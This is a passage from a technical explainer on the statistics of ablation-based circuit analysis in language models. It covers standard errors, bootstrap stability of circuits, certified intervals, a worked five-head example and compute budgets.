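If the standard deviation is 0.5 between inputs and 0.6 between draws, then 100 inputs with 15 draws each give a standard error of 0.052. Using 1,500 inputs with one draw each takes the same number of ablated runs and lowers the standard error to 0.020. Extra draws reduce only the error from variation between draws, so new inputs, when available, are usually the better use of computing power.

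This formula fails if every clean input uses the same 15 reference prompts. An unusual reference prompt then shifts all the results in the same direction, and adding clean inputs doesn't remove the error. Mean ablation has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the method inserts a single vector. That vector is computed from a sample, so the researcher should recompute it from several separate sets of reference inputs.

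A researcher can measure sensitivity to the distribution itself by applying both replacements to the same clean inputs and subtracting one effect from the other for each input. This cancels variation that affects both replacements equally. Comparing the average difference with its standard error shows whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, builds a statistical method on this separation. It treats every score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and then calculates an interval for that average. For scores between 0 and 1 and a sample size chosen in advance, a general bound says that the sample average is within ε of the true one with probability 1 − δ if

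n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore takes 738 samples.

Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a compressed version of it. The intervention swapped each retained hidden value, with probability p, for its value on another image, and the score measured how closely the two networks' outputs then agreed. For p between 0.05 and 0.2, agreement was 0.94–0.99 on three measures. At p = 0.5, which is a harsher test because it replaces half the values, agreement fell to 0.67 on one measure and 0.58 on another. The intervals were only about 0.07 wide, so sampling error can't explain the fall.

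Asiaee acknowledges that a narrow interval does not make the distribution appropriate. In its patching experiments, the method also clips scores to between 0 and 1. Clipping counts a recovery of 140% as complete and a harmful patch as having no effect, so it would hide the changes of sign that a sensitivity test needs to detect.

Ordinary intervals also assume that the researcher doesn't keep checking the results and stop when they look good. Asiaee's intervals remain valid under repeated checking. Testing many components creates a similar problem, since the largest of 144 measured effects is probably somewhat inflated by luck. Researchers can correct for the number of tests and should remeasure the selected components on new inputs.

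### Resampling a whole circuit

Searching for a circuit can magnify sampling error, because the search keeps components above a cutoff and discards those just below it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

They created 100 datasets by *bootstrap resampling*, which draws examples from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They used the gradient method EAP-IG to search for a circuit on each dataset, then compared pairs of circuits by their *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

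The average Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap resampling, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. It is odd that bootstrap resampling scored lower than new datasets, because it is supposed to imitate drawing new data. For Llama on IOI, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in more than the resampling. The bootstrap and new-dataset averages also include GPT-2 small's perfect score on subject-verb agreement, where the circuit has only one edge, while the paraphrasing average leaves that task out.

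Méloux and colleagues traced part of the instability to variation in edge effects across inputs. When they measured exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With EAP, a gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. They describe a component's effect as a volatile random variable instead of a fixed property. But the average can still be precise, because with a standard deviation of half the mean, 100 independent inputs would give a standard error of 5% of the mean.

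A better approximation can make circuits more consistent across samples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher changed how the search weights its gradients, and the circuits it found on different samples overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

The results of Méloux and colleagues can also be used to compare sampling error with the effect of the choice of replacement. They ran the same search on fixed data, once with counterfactual ablation and once with mean ablation. Their figures give the Jaccard index between the two circuits in five cases.

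| Model and task | Same method, resampled data | Counterfactual and mean ablation, same data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Llama (instruction-tuned), subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Llama (instruction-tuned), Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.57 |

In all five cases, resampling the data changed the circuit more than changing the replacement did. A researcher who tested the two replacements on different samples could easily have blamed the replacement for differences that came from the data.

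The replacement still mattered in some cases, and each figure in the last column compares only one pair of circuits. Whether the mean is pooled across token positions or computed separately for each can matter more than the choice between mean and counterfactual ablation. On Greater-Than, the circuits found with these two kinds of mean had a Jaccard index of 0.30. Méloux and colleagues highlight a lower figure of 0.086 for the same task, but the two searches in that comparison also differed in how they combined scores across examples.

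They recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This standard is strict for small circuits, and most circuits in the study had fewer than 30 edges. For example, two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge share six of their eight distinct edges, which gives an index of 0.75.

Listing how often each edge appears is more informative. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

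For noise ablation, one study recommends repeating the search at several noise levels. It tested nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic around 0.2, so a result from a single amplitude in that range would be hard to trust.

### An example with five heads

The figures in this example are invented. They show how much replacing each head lowers the logit difference.

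| Head | Mean ablation | Counterfactual ablation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The *Spearman correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a head's two ranks and n is the number of heads, then

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

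B falls from second to fourth, while C and D each rise one place. The sum of d² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The top two heads are A and B under mean ablation, and A and C under counterfactual ablation, so the two sets share one head.

A correlation of 0.70 is weak evidence with only five heads, because two random orderings of five reach 0.70 or higher about 12% of the time. The correlation also depends on the order of D and B under counterfactual ablation, where D is ahead by only 0.1. If each effect has a standard error of 0.15, that order is uncertain, and reversing it would raise the correlation to 0.90.

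The change in the top two is better supported. B is ahead of C by 0.6 under mean ablation and behind by 0.6 under counterfactual ablation. If the errors are independent, each gap is almost three times its standard error.

The claim that A has the largest effect holds under both methods, although the report should give both effect sizes, 1.2 and 0.8. The claims that B is the second most important head and that A and B are the main heads for the task do not hold under both. D's effect is consistent across the two methods, but it is too small to distinguish from zero at this precision.

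E has no measured effect under either replacement, but the model may still use it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, notes that an ablation can have no effect because the network distributes the information over several components. A backup component could also have taken over when E was replaced.

The results for B may disagree because B carries information that both prompts in a pair share, such as the sentence template. If so, its effect under mean ablation should shrink when the researcher takes a separate mean for each template. If the effect stays at 0.9, the mean may be disrupting the later layers, which optimal ablation could test.

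C's effect more than doubles under counterfactual ablation, as might happen if C carries the name that changes. Mean ablation would then remove its support for the correct name, while swapping in its counterfactual activation would make it support the wrong one. Running the swap in the other direction as well would show how much of the effect depends on C's interaction with the rest of the network.

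### Reporting several distributions together

For each distribution, researchers should report the size and sign of every main effect with an interval. They should also report the rank correlation between distributions and the overlap between their top k components. All of these are useful because ranks can agree while effect sizes differ, and a rank correlation can fall just because unimportant heads have changed places.

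Researchers should choose the distributions and k before seeing the results. Otherwise they can keep trying replacements until one agrees with the original finding, or choose the k that gives the best overlap. Asiaee recommends reporting a small family of distributions, such as a weak and a strong intervention. If researchers later discover a fault, as Gao and Gao did when their reference prompts leaked the answer, they should publish both sets of results and explain the fault.

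Averaging effects across distributions into one score can hide differences between heads. In the last column of the example, B and C tie at 0.5, although they respond to the two ablations in opposite ways. The average also depends on which methods the researcher includes. If zero ablation gave the same effects as mean ablation, adding it would put B ahead of C, 0.63 to 0.43, without any new information about either head.

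Averaging results across intervention distributions makes sense only if the researcher wants to know the effect of that particular mixture and can justify the weights. Averaging over draws from one distribution is different, because every draw helps estimate the same quantity.

### Costs and a minimum version

Exact ablation takes one run of the model for each component and clean input. For the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, mean ablation takes 14,400 runs, while resample ablation with 15 draws takes 216,000. Testing connections takes far more runs. Méloux and colleagues count two per edge and input, or about 6.5 million for 100 inputs in GPT-2 small.

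Gradient approximations take much less compute. Edge attribution patching, for example, scores every connection using two forward passes and one backward pass. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language models and agents, describes the usual compromise, in which researchers screen components with gradients and then test the most promising ones exactly. But the gradient scores are noisy, and screening under one intervention distribution may discard components that matter under another.

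For a model with 5,000 heads, a reasonable minimum would be as follows.

1. Write down the claim, one distribution that matches it, and one that preserves different information.
2. Screen all the heads with gradients under both distributions, using 100 prompts. Keep the top 15 from each list and add ten random heads from the rest.
3. Ablate these heads exactly under both distributions, on 100 new prompts. With at most 40 heads, this takes up to 8,000 runs, compared with a million for all 5,000.
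4. Save the effect for every prompt, and resample the prompts to calculate intervals for the sizes, ranks and overlap. This requires no further runs.

Testing the random heads is only a rough check on whether the screen missed anything. If 5% of the rejected heads had large effects, a sample of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time.

Testing a finished circuit takes less compute than searching for one, because the researcher replaces many components in a single run. Asiaee tested five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small by restoring their clean activations in corrupted runs. Using an interval method that needs fewer samples when the scores vary little, it took 102 to 118 samples to establish that each circuit recovered at least 90% of the clean behaviour on average. When the variance is this low, researchers with enough compute for only one search can still test the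 resulting circuit under several distributions with a few hundred more runs.
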